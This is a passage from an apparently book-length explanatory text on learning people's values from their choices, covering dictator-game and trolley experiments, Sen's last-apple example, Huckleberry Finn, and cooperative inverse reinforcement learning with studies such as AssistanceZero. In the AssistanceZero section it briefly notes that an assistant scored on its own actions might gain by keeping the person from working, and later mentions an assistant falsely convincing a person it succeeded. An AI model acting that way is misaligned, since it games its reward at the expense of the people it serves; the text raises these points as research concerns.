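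The earlier calculation about Mara's beliefs assumed that she was equally likely to be misled whether or not she cared about hens. That assumption fails if people choose to stay ignorant. If Mara cares a great deal, she reads the back of the carton. If she doesn't care, she has no reason to read it or to avoid it. If she deliberately looks away, she probably cares somewhat and expects that reading the label would make her feel obliged to buy something she'd rather not. An assistant that took her cheap purchases as evidence of indifference would miss this. It would also be wrong to treat every unread label as a sign of guilt, since people skip labels out of laziness too.

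### Giving when taking is possible

In the standard dictator game, giving nothing is the most selfish choice available. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) reports an experiment with nearly 200 dictators, some of whom could also take money from the other player. Each player received $5, and the dictator received another $5 to keep or share. When dictators could only keep or share the extra money, 71 percent gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, 35 percent gave something, about 45 percent neither gave nor took, and 20 percent took the dollar. When they could take up to $5, only 10 percent gave anything and more than 60 percent took.

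Someone who has a fixed ranking of outcomes and prefers giving $1 to giving nothing should still prefer it when taking becomes possible. The new option can lead such people to take, but it cannot make them switch from giving to doing nothing. Yet the share of dictators who did nothing rose from 29 to about 45 percent. An observer would conclude that most people like to give money to strangers after seeing only the original game, but that most like to take it after seeing only the last version.

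In another version, both players had earned their money by working, and two-thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took, which fits neither conclusion. The experiment shows that people respond to what they think the situation permits. List stresses that people did not uniformly choose the most selfish option in any version, so the results do not show that generosity is merely pretense.

Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that the option to take could reverse people's generosity, and he offers two explanations. Giving may be an artefact of the experiment, since people can guess what a researcher is interested in when the researcher hands them money and asks how much they want to give away. Or the value of an option may really depend on the other options available. Other economists have suggested that an option to take makes dictators feel entitled to all the money, or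 that people dislike taking more than they enjoy giving.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes a field version of the game in which people received gambling chips that they could share with a stranger, without knowing that they were in an experiment. None of the 60 gave any away. When Edward Lazear and colleagues let dictators opt out of the game, sharing fell from 61 to 23 percent, so many people who share when asked would apparently prefer not to be asked.

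If Mara gives £5 whenever a charity collector stops her, her AI assistant might set up a monthly donation for her. But if she also crosses the street to avoid collectors, her gifts may show only that she finds it hard to say no.

### The last apple in the bowl

In 1993 Amartya Sen gave a more everyday example of a choice that depends on what other options are available. A dinner guest who likes apples sees only one left in the fruit bowl and politely takes nothing. When the bowl holds two apples, she takes one.

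| What she can choose | What she does | What a fixed ranking would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Apple A, or nothing | Takes nothing | Nothing above apple A |
| Apple A, apple B, or nothing | Takes apple A | Apple A above nothing |

The two rankings contradict each other, so no reward function that gives one number to each apple and another to going without can make both choices best. Assuming noisy rationality does not help much. Suppose the assistant sees both bowls equally often and picks the values that best fit her behaviour, treating the apples as equally good. It will rate an apple slightly below nothing and attribute the rest of her behaviour to error. It will then expect her to decline the single apple 59 percent of the time and to take one of the two apples equally often. She does both every time out of good manners, which the assistant has mistaken for nearly random choice.

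The usual solution is to describe the options more fully. Taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving one for somebody else are different acts. Once the assistant distinguishes them, she has a consistent ranking, with taking an apple and leaving one first, taking nothing second and taking the last apple last. The same approach works for List's dictators, since giving nothing when one could have taken $5 is a kind of restraint.

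However, this repair works on any set of choices, because if the assistant may add the whole menu to the description of each option, no choice can contradict another. Ten different items can form 1,023 menus, which makes 5,120 combinations of an item with a menu, and each combination occurs on exactly one menu. The assistant could rank all of them without contradiction and still be unable to predict what the guest would choose from an unfamiliar bowl. A useful description has to include some features of the menu and ignore others. The philosopher John Broome proposed that two options should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This is sensible, but it requires another normative assumption, about what people may reasonably care about.

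Menus can also matter because of what people learn from them. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would decline if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer would lower their opinion of the acquaintance. An assistant needs to distinguish this change of belief from the rule of courtesy that leads a guest to leave the apple.

Mara's choice of eggs may work the same way. With caged eggs on the shelf, she might buy barn eggs and feel she has done enough. If the shop stopped selling caged eggs, barn eggs would be the lowest-welfare option, and she might move up to free-range. An assistant with fixed weights for price and welfare would keep ordering barn eggs, because removing an option she never chose doesn't change how it scores the others.

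### Real shocks and imaginary ones

If conduct depends so much on the setting, the assistant could ask people what they would do. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) compared real and hypothetical choices between making money and sparing another person painful electric shocks. People were significantly more willing to inflict harm for money when the choice was real, according to a summary by the team's research unit in Cambridge (MRC CBU, 2012). An assistant that relied on the hypothetical answers would overestimate how much people sacrifice for strangers. In a second study, as the researchers added context to the hypothetical question, the answers moved closer to what people really did. Some of the gap therefore seems to come from how poorly people imagine a situation.

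Conduct and moral judgment can also diverge in the other direction. Psychologists often study moral judgment with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a version with live animals. Each student saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. In 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students did not know that.

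Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16 percent did not intervene to spare the five mice. Of 83 others who only read a description, 34 percent said they would not intervene. People were therefore more willing to harm one mouse to spare five when the choice seemed real than when it was hypothetical. FeldmanHall's participants behaved worse than they said they would, while many people would say Bostyn's behaved better, so an assistant cannot simply assume that everyone's conduct falls short of their stated morals by a fixed amount.

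The students had also rated ten written dilemmas beforehand. A stronger preference for minimizing total harm in those dilemmas predicted what some students said they would do about the mice, but did not significantly predict what the other students actually did. Measures of empathy and psychopathy didn't predict their decisions either. Even empathy for mice was unrelated to the decision, though students with more of it felt more uncomfortable while deciding. The button presses alone therefore wouldn't have shown which students cared about mice.

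Critics think that Bostyn and colleagues drew too strong a conclusion about prediction. In *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, Evans and Brandt (2019) reanalysed the data and found no significant difference between how well the ratings predicted real and hypothetical choices. The original figures support this finding. A one-unit rise in the preference for minimizing harm multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the hypothetical case and by 1.35 in the real one, and the difference between these effects is smaller than its standard error. Plunkett and Greene (2019) also disputed the reading of the data, though they agreed that hypothetical judgments cannot replace the study of real decisions. Students were on average 55 percent certain that no shock would come, which makes the "real" condition a weaker test of real behaviour,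 although the results did not depend on how sceptical they were.

Later experiments have found a modest link. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) had 794 participants make choices about real, painful shocks to human volunteers. Two volunteers would be shocked unless the participant redirected the current to a third. Answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted these choices. Bostyn calls the link "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

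Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the people on the tracks with other participants' $1 bonuses. His 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley questions four to five years earlier. Those who had consistently minimized deaths in their earlier answers were 13 percentage points more likely to minimize the number of lost bonuses in every scenario where the numbers differed. Those who had chosen to do nothing and let more people die were 18 points more likely to do nothing and let more bonuses be lost. Earlier answers were much worse at predicting who would pull the lever when that destroyed more bonuses than it saved. It is impressive that there was any link after so long, but a dollar is a small stake.

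In the second half of Bostyn's experiment with volunteers, participants who had watched the shocks faced the same choice again, and about a third switched. Bostyn writes that people's first decision did not predict their second. An algorithm that treated the two rounds as the same situation would infer that many participants were choosing nearly at random. But most of the switchers explained that they wanted to spread the pain fairly, so that nobody suffered twice. Others had left the pair to be shocked because they believed pain is easier to bear in company, so an algorithm would also be wrong to class them as people who refuse on principle to cause harm.

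Even the wording of a question affects what an assistant learns. In *Discrepancies between judgment and choice of action in moral dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and Mancini (2013) gave 240 people 24 dilemmas and asked either whether an action was acceptable or whether they would do it. Closeness to the potential victim influenced what people said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. A mother who says she would save her own child before two strangers may not think morality requires this.

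### What a costly choice reveals

Still, what people say is not a better guide than what they do. People can easily tell a researcher that they would never hurt a stranger for money, or tell an assistant that they care about hens. Paying for the hens' welfare every week is harder to fake, and the earlier model of Mara's purchases can show how much the price affects her choices.

Suppose again that Mara's weight on the hens is either 0 or 4, that β is 1, and that she knows how the hens live. The odds that she cares are the probability that her weight is 4 divided by the probability that it is 0. Each purchase multiplies these odds by some factor if it is evidence that she cares, or divides them by some factor if it is evidence that she doesn't.

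| Extra cost of the better eggs | If she buys the better eggs, the odds that she cares are | If she buys the cheap eggs, the odds that she cares are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | multiplied by 2 | divided by 28 |
| 2 | multiplied by 7 | divided by 7 |
| 4 | multiplied by 28 | divided by 2 |

If the better eggs cost no more, buying them is only weak evidence that Mara cares, because half of indifferent shoppers would do the same, but refusing them is strong evidence that she doesn't. At a premium of 4, an indifferent Mara would almost never buy them, so a single purchase is strong evidence that she cares. Buying the cheap eggs is then weak evidence of indifference, because a Mara who cares would do so half the time. An assistant should therefore learn a lot when someone makes a large sacrifice to be kind or declines a kindness that requires none, and much less when someone is kind at little sacrifice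 or doesn't make a large one.

The cost has to matter to the person paying it, and four units may not matter to a rich shopper. A donor who gets a hospital wing named after her has received something in return for her money, and someone who orders free-range eggs in front of vegetarian friends may be doing it to win their approval.

People can also behave more honestly than they predict. In 2011, Rimma Teper and colleagues gave some students a maths test on which they could cheat and asked other students to predict whether they themselves would cheat on it. The test-takers cheated less than the others had predicted of themselves. An assistant that relied on the predictions would underestimate people's honesty.

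### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Sometimes a person's conduct is better than their principles, as in Bennett's example of Huckleberry Finn. While Huck and Jim drift down the river towards the free states, Jim says he will save up to buy his wife out of slavery, and that they will then buy their two children or have someone steal them. Huck is horrified, because the children belong to a man who has never done him any harm. He paddles off to report Jim. Two armed men looking for runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black, and Huck finds himself saying that the man is white.

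Huck blames himself afterwards for not giving Jim up, but decides he would have felt just as bad if he had. This is a problem for any assistant that treats regret as a sign that someone missed their aim, because Huck expects to regret either choice.

Bennett describes the conflict as one between Huck's sympathy and a bad morality. He holds that sympathy is a feeling, not a moral judgment, but that people should use their sympathies to check their principles. He contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who thought it virtuous for SS men to carry out mass murder despite any sympathy they felt. Sympathy can also mislead, as when a parent cannot bear to give a child a painful treatment the child needs.

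In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck is moved by more than squeamishness. On the raft, Jim has talked to Huck about his hopes and fears, and Huck has come to see Jim as a person much like himself. On her view, Jim's personhood makes it wrong to hand him over, and Huck responds to it even though he could not name it as a moral reason. Arpaly therefore thinks Huck does the right thing for the right reason and deserves praise for it.

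The difference matters for what an assistant should learn. If Huck were only squeamish, the assistant could expect him to hand Jim over as soon as someone else offered to do the unpleasant part. If Arpaly is right, Huck would still try to protect Jim. The novel supports her reading. Huck later writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is, but after thinking about their journey together he tears it up, even though he believes he will go to hell for it.

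An assistant should learn Huck's concern for Jim as a value and his view of slavery as a belief about how he ought to act. It should give the concern more weight when predicting and serving him, because it explains what he does in several quite different situations, at great personal sacrifice. Huck also thinks it is low to betray a friend who trusts him, so one of his own convictions counts against turning Jim in.

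Mara also acts against her stated judgment, but buying cheap eggs saves her money. Self-interest or habit can easily explain her lapse, but neither explains why Huck would risk damnation for Jim. This gives an assistant some reason to side with Mara's regret and with Huck's conduct. The reason is not decisive, because fanatics also make great sacrifices. A sacrifice shows how strongly someone holds a value, but judging Huck's sympathy to be better than his principles requires an outside standard.

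### Choosing which conduct to learn from

A single choice is poor evidence even when it is real and requires a sacrifice. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, calls the evidence that dilemma answers predict moral conduct "rather mixed", and notes that many of the studies measured each with a single observation, which contains a lot of random error. Vives and Caspar (2025), in *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts*, similarly point out that the well-known result of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 65 percent of participants gave the maximum shock, comes from only one of many versions of the experiment.

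Mara's assistant would do best to vary the setting in which she chooses. Besides telling her how the hens live and watching what she buys at different prices, it could offer her different ranges of eggs and see what she picks. It could also keep a record of her orders, so that it can recognize when she is making up for an earlier one. The record should include her annoyance after a week of buying cheap eggs, since feelings can reveal a concern that choices don't, as they did with the mice. Orders she places alone are better evidence than those she places with guests in the kitchen.

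The AI should also look beyond Mara's egg purchases. Suppose she has donated every month for years to a charity that rescues hens, without anyone asking her to, and kept donating through a pay cut. Those donations would be better evidence of how much she cares than all her grocery receipts.

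## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Mara bought eggs and supported a hen charity for her own reasons, and her assistant had to work out her values from those choices. If she knows it is learning from her, she can help by choosing examples that make her values plain, and the assistant can ask about whatever is still unclear. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this as a two-player game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

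### From watching to playing

An assistant that adopted the reward function it inferred would try to get the person's morning coffee for itself, so the game gives it the permanent objective of maximizing the person's reward. Learning by watching is also limited because efficient people make poor teachers. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee shows only the steps that cup required. A good teacher would also point out the spare coffee and explain what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long. A good learner would ask what the button with the steam symbol does and make some bad coffee under supervision. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) leaves all of this out because it assumes the person works alone while the assistant watches.

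### The rules of the game

A CIRL game has these parts:

| Part | What it is | In Mara's case |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible situations | What the shop stocks and charges |
| *A*<sub>P</sub> and *A*<sub>A</sub> | The actions open to the person and to the assistant | Buying a carton, placing an order, asking or answering a question |
| *T* | The probability of each next situation, given the present one and both actions | Whether the order arrives |
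| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | The weights she might put on the hens' welfare |
| *R*(*s*, *a*<sub>P</sub>, *a*<sub>A</sub>; θ) | The reward when the players take these actions in situation *s* | How good the week's shopping is by her standards |
| *P*<sub>0</sub> | The starting probabilities of the situations and of θ | How common each weight is among shoppers like her |
| γ | The discount factor | How much less next month's eggs count than today's |

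The game begins with a starting situation and a θ drawn at random from *P*<sub>0</sub>. Both players know *P*<sub>0</sub>, but only the person sees θ, which stays the same throughout. At each step both players see the situation and choose an action, and then each sees what the other did. Both receive the reward *R*, and the game moves on to a new situation. The assistant can base its choices on the situations and actions it has seen, but it doesn't see the rewards, which could reveal θ.

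Both players try to maximize their expected total discounted reward. Because they share one reward function, the game needs no separate bonus for teaching or learning. Whenever a better-informed assistant will do more good later, the person gains from teaching and the assistant gains from learning. An earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues also had an assistant help someone with a hidden goal, but it treated the person as part of the assistant's environment, so the person had no reason to teach.

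### Three theorems

When two cooperating players each know things the other doesn't, the time general methods need to solve their game grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that CIRL games are much easier to solve, because θ is the only private information. Their proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players can see. Before each move, the coordinator gives the person instructions for every possible θ, such as "buy the free-range eggs if you care about hens, and the cheap ones if you don't." The person follows the instruction that matches their own θ.

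This leaves only the coordinator's problem, which is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In this standard type of problem, a single agent must act without seeing everything that matters. The number of hidden states is just the number of situations times the number of possible θs.

As a result, the assistant doesn't need to remember the history of the game. There is always a best pair of policies that depends only on the present situation and the assistant's belief, which is the probability it gives to each θ. An assistant that is 90 percent sure that Mara cares about hens can act the same way whether its confidence came from a year of receipts or a single conversation.

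Another theorem covers games with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase, in which the assistant acts alone. The assistant gets no more evidence about θ during deployment, so its best policy is to maximize reward as if θ equaled its average under the assistant's belief. The theorem makes precise Russell's remark that an assistant with nothing left to learn might as well pursue an average.

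The remaining theorem is about how the person should behave in the learning phase. An expert demonstration is the behavior that earns the person the most reward at that moment, ignoring its effect on what the assistant believes. If the person gives expert demonstrations, the assistant's best response is ordinary IRL. But in some games, the person's best response to an assistant that uses IRL is not an expert demonstration. In those games, a person who understands how the assistant learns has a reason to depart from the expert demonstrations it expects.

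These results describe the best that two players could do if they agreed on their policies before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the person to follow an agreed policy, and they leave open how two independent players would come to coordinate.

### Two gifts that steer a hundred

The proof that expert demonstrations can be a mistake uses an example about making paperclips and staples, but the same numbers work for charitable gifts. Suppose Mara divides two gifts between a hen rescue charity and a food bank. The assistant sees how she divides them and then gives on her behalf from a larger fund, which can cover either 50 gifts to each cause or 90 gifts to one of them. A gift to the hen charity is worth θ to Mara and a gift to the food bank is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The assistant starts out thinking every θ equally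 likely.

Mara's θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers the food bank. Giving it both gifts is worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 to her, while giving one gift to each cause is worth 0.49 + 0.51 = 1. The expert demonstration is therefore to give both to the food bank.

An assistant that expects expert demonstrations learns from this only that θ is below 0.5. The remaining values average 0.25. At that average, 90 gifts to the food bank appear to be worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 and an even split only 50, so the assistant gives all 90 to the food bank. By Mara's real values, those gifts are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, less than an even split.

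| Mara gives | Worth to her | The assistant then gives | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to the food bank | 1.02 | 90 to the food bank | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 to each | 1.00 | 50 to each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

By giving one to each, Mara loses 0.02 on her own gifts and gains 4.1 on the assistant's.

The same calculation shows when teaching is worthwhile. One gift to each gives a total of 1 + 50 = 51, while two gifts to the food bank give 92 × (1 − θ). The even split is therefore at least as good when θ is 41/92 (about 0.446) or more. By symmetry, it is no longer better once θ exceeds 51/92 (about 0.554). In equilibrium, Mara gives one to each whenever her θ lies between these limits, and the assistant takes an even split to mean "roughly equal" instead of "exactly equal". The average θ in that range is still 0.5, so the assistant splits its own gifts evenly, and neither player can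 do better by changing policy.

After Mara's lesson, the assistant does almost as well for her as it would if it knew θ exactly. An assistant that knew θ would split its gifts evenly for any θ between 4/9 and 5/9, or about 0.444 and 0.556. The equilibrium falls short of this only in two narrow strips at the edges of that range, where Mara would lose more by giving the lesson than she would gain from the assistant's better choice.

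### Showing the way around a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a larger problem. The person steers a robot around a grid for half the available time while the assistant watches. The assistant then starts from a random place and has to collect reward by itself. Each square's reward depends on either three or ten features, each centred on a point of the grid. The assistant knows where these points are but not the features' weights, which make up θ and can be positive or negative.

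When a map has two high-reward areas, an expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the assistant learns little about the other. A more instructive demonstration includes visits to both. The researchers wrote an algorithm that produces such demonstrations by trading off the reward along a path against how well the path conveys the person's reward function to an assistant using IRL.

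The experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly chosen sets of weights for each number of features. After instructive demonstrations, the assistant's reward was significantly closer to that of an assistant that knew the true weights than it was after the other kind, and its estimate of the reward function was also more accurate. On two of the three measures, the advantage of instructive demonstrations was larger with three features than with ten, probably because there was less to teach.

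A follow-up varied how well the assistant expected the person to choose. An assistant that expected random behaviour learned nothing from the demonstrations. One that expected perfection also did badly, because many different reward functions have the same best path. Teaching worked best when the assistant expected the person to be good but fallible.

The person in all these tests was simulated, and the simulated teacher knew the assistant's learning algorithm. The experiment therefore shows how much good teaching could help, but not whether real people would teach that way.

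### Teaching and expecting to be taught

Research on human teaching offers a more realistic model of the person. People choose examples to suit a learner, and learners take into account that the teacher chose them. Fisac, Gates and colleagues built this into CIRL in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017). In their model, a pedagogic person considers how each action will affect the assistant's belief, and a pragmatic assistant interprets the person's actions as coming from someone who is thinking about what the assistant will learn.

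The person still follows the noisy rationality formula, but the value of an action now includes the help it will bring later:

*P*(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × what the team can expect to achieve after this action)

This makes the calculation circular, because what the team can achieve depends on how the assistant interprets the person's action, and the right interpretation depends on how the person chooses actions. The researchers work backwards from the end of the game to look for a solution in which the person's choices and the assistant's interpretations are consistent with each other.

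They tested it in a simulated kitchen. The person wants soup, but the assistant at first believes they want salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. When the time comes to add spinach, the person waits instead. An assistant that uses ordinary IRL does not correct its belief and fails to make the soup. A pragmatic assistant infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. The person acts the same way in both cases, and only the assistant's interpretation differs.

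With four possible recipes, the team's chance of cooking the right one was as follows:

| How reliably the person chooses | Ordinary IRL | Pedagogic person and pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always picks the best action | 71% | 100% |

These results are calculated for a person who behaves exactly as the model assumes. The method also leaves a coordination problem. Pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one", and either convention works as long as both players follow it. People usually choose the obvious one, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer it.

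### When the person isn't giving a lesson

A pragmatic assistant can make serious mistakes about someone who isn't trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of an assistant that sees someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. Someone who isn't teaching might use the pavement even if walking on the grass is allowed, but a teacher would cross the grass to show this. A pragmatic assistant assumes the person is teaching, so it becomes too confident that walking on the grass is forbidden.

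Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly assuming a person is teaching is at least as bad as wrongly assuming they aren't. A literal assistant, which assumes the person isn't teaching, does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher, provided that the teacher's efforts improve on ordinary behaviour. With a non-teacher, a literal assistant does at least as well as a pragmatic one, which assumes the person is teaching, because the literal assistant's model of the person is correct. So a literal assistant with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic assistant with a non-teacher. The proof holds for any game in which both players have the same payoff.

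They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or cost points. Some participants just collected points. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and they tended to visit several safe colours and loop over safe tiles. The literal assistant inferred the safe colours more accurately from the routes of people who weren't teaching. Surprisingly, it also did slightly better with people who were teaching, though that difference was not statistically significant.

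Part of the reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70 percent of the people trying to teach. In simulations, this much variation lowered the pragmatic assistant's accuracy to 90 percent and hardly affected the literal assistant's, but it was not enough to explain the whole result. Giving the pragmatic assistant a model that predicted people's routes better didn't help, because a model can be better at predicting actions but worse for inferring the aims behind them.

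Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend pragmatic assistants by showing that a literal one can be impossible to correct. A person and an assistant are building one of two shapes and have two blocks left to place, one each. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A and puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted B would do the same half the time, so if the assistant's probability for A was *b* beforehand, it is now

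*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/2) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*)

If *b* was 0.2, it rises only to 0.33, so the assistant still expects B, puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the assistant puts its own at the side and again completes B. Whenever *b* starts below 1/3, nothing the person can do will get them shape A. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help, because both moves are perfectly rational for someone who wants B.

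A pragmatic assistant takes a block at the side to mean A and a block on top to mean B. The person loses nothing by following this convention, since starting on top works equally well for someone who wants B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games where teaching has no downside of this kind and each goal has its own signal, a single round of pragmatic reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies, and that computing this pair takes no longer than solving the game with the goal known.

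They argue that a pragmatic assistant gives people more control, even if its model of the person is imperfect, because it responds more strongly to what they do. But their guarantee assumes a person who almost never makes mistakes, and strong responses cause trouble when someone makes a careless move. The safest course is probably for the assistant to read conduct literally by default and let people say when they are teaching it. Milli and Dragan make the related suggestion of building assistants that are easier to teach.

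### From four recipes to 10<sup>400</sup> houses

Early CIRL games had to be tiny because the imaginary coordinator's instructions must specify an action for every possible θ. With three actions and ten possible θs, there are already 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 sets of instructions at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant to the game. Its method also works for people who are not fully rational. In the larger games it made solvable, the person taught and the assistant interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

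Even so, researchers mostly studied games with about ten possible θs or fewer until *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house in a world of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The finished house is θ, which has more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible values. Correctly placing or removing a block earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one, whichever player does it.

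A standard reinforcement learning method failed almost completely. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Scoring it only on its own actions helped a little, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because an assistant might then earn a higher score by keeping the person from doing the work.

Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts both the finished house and the person's next action from what has happened so far. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, then uses these predictions to plan. Working with a simulated person on houses it had not seen in training, the assistant built 27 percent of the house, and the person had to place or break 158 blocks instead of 200.

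The choice of simulated person matters because the assistant learns to cooperate with it. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions with recordings of five people building houses. Versions that maximized reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Versions that only imitated the recordings predicted people's actions well but built too slowly. The best versions combined imitation with planning, and the researchers used one to train the assistant for a study with human participants.

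Each participant built the same house alone and with three different helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 on average, an expert human helper 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate a human helper 1.7. With AssistanceZero they needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it would remove the rest of the extra blocks.

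This is the best evidence so far that the cooperative game can produce an assistant people find useful. But a house is an unusually convenient choice of θ, because anyone can check each block against the plan.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that the two players repeat many times, with a θ that may change from round to round. Both players learn as they go, using efficient algorithms, and over time their average reward reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Many games will go better than this, but no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The assistant in this version sees the reward after each round, so Mara would have to give every grocery order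 an accurate score.

### Goals that change and questions worth asking

People add to and revise their goals during a conversation. Someone may ask for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, then remember that it has to be dairy-free. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the fixed θ with a changing set of goals written in ordinary language. After each turn, a language model proposes goals, drops those that no longer seem likely, and ranks the rest by comparing them in pairs. In tests on shopping, household tasks and coding, at least one version of the method matched or outperformed assistants that worked from the conversation or a summary of it. Language models played the users and did most of the scoring.

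A smaller test shows that the difficulty lies in coming up with candidate goals. On 30 multiple-choice questions, the method always picked the right goal when that goal was among the candidates. When the language model had to generate the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33 percent, about the same as without the method. Similarly, an assistant could weigh evidence about Mara's values very well and still never consider that she might care about hens.

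The assistant also has to decide when a question is worth the interruption. Suppose Mara's weight on the hens is equally likely to be 0 or 4. If free-range eggs cost 2 units more, the two cartons are equally good on average. A truthful answer would let the assistant gain 2 units in half the cases, so it is worth 1 unit per order. If free-range eggs cost only 0.1 units more, the assistant should buy them without asking, because an answer would save 0.1 units in half the cases and so is worth only 0.05. The assistant is equally uncertain about Mara's weight in both cases, but it has little reason to ask her in the second.

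*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to assistants based on language models. Its assistant keeps a list of things the user might want, predicts how the user would answer a question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a simulated kitchen, users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Given examples of other users' preferences, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the current user's preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, it asked less when users could easily correct its answer afterwards. It plans only one question ahead, and the researchers have yet to test it with real users.

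Ordinary language models are worse at judging when they know enough to act. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, gave 14 models vague requests from simulated users and checked whether each model had identified the intended task, out of 15 candidates, by the time it started work. The models succeeded on average 22 percent of the time in shopping, 28 percent in professional work and 32 percent in coding. Humans in the same role reached 48 percent. Some models started work after only one or two turns. The researchers ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, which may have lowered their scores, although Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models generally asked fewer questions when they reasoned more.

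Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in a cooperative game to address this. One model would play a person with a task in mind, the assistant would talk with it over several turns, and another model would judge the outcome against that task. The assistant would have a reason to ask about the task, and it would gain nothing by convincing the person that it had succeeded when it hadn't.

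### Teaching a moral weight

When θ is a moral weight, a person can benefit from making a small sacrifice to teach the assistant that weight. Suppose Mara's weight on the hens is 4, free-range eggs cost 5 units more than cheap ones this week, and from next week the assistant will order her eggs at the usual premium of 2. If she considers only this week, she should buy the cheap eggs, because choosing free-range would be worth 4 − 5 = −1 to her. But the assistant will also learn from her choice. It initially considers weights of 0 and 4 equally likely, interprets her choice using the noisy rationality formula with β = 1, and will then act on the average weight.

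| This week Mara buys | Probability that she cares | Average weight | What the assistant will order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap eggs | 42% | 1.7 | Cheap eggs |
| Free-range eggs | 98% | 3.9 | Free-range eggs |

She gives up 1 unit once and gains 2 units every week from then on. She can also choose when to do this. If she usually gives in and buys the cheap carton but regrets it, she can pick a day when she feels resolute to teach the assistant the value she endorses instead.

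This example also shows the danger of expecting a lesson. If the assistant is going to place ten orders, teaching is worth 10 × 2 − 1 = 19 units to a Mara who cares. A pragmatic assistant would expect such a Mara to teach almost every time, so it would take one cheap carton as near-certain proof that she doesn't care. If she cares but was in a hurry, she would get ten weeks of caged eggs. A literal assistant would put the chance that she doesn't care at only 58 percent, and a single free-range purchase at the usual price would lead it to conclude that she probably does.

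People also like to look generous when they know someone is watching. The shared reward partly protects Mara against this, because if she exaggerates how much she cares, the assistant will spend her money on hens. But that only works if she minds the expense more than she enjoys looking good. Before she gives a lesson, the assistant should remind her how it will use what she teaches.

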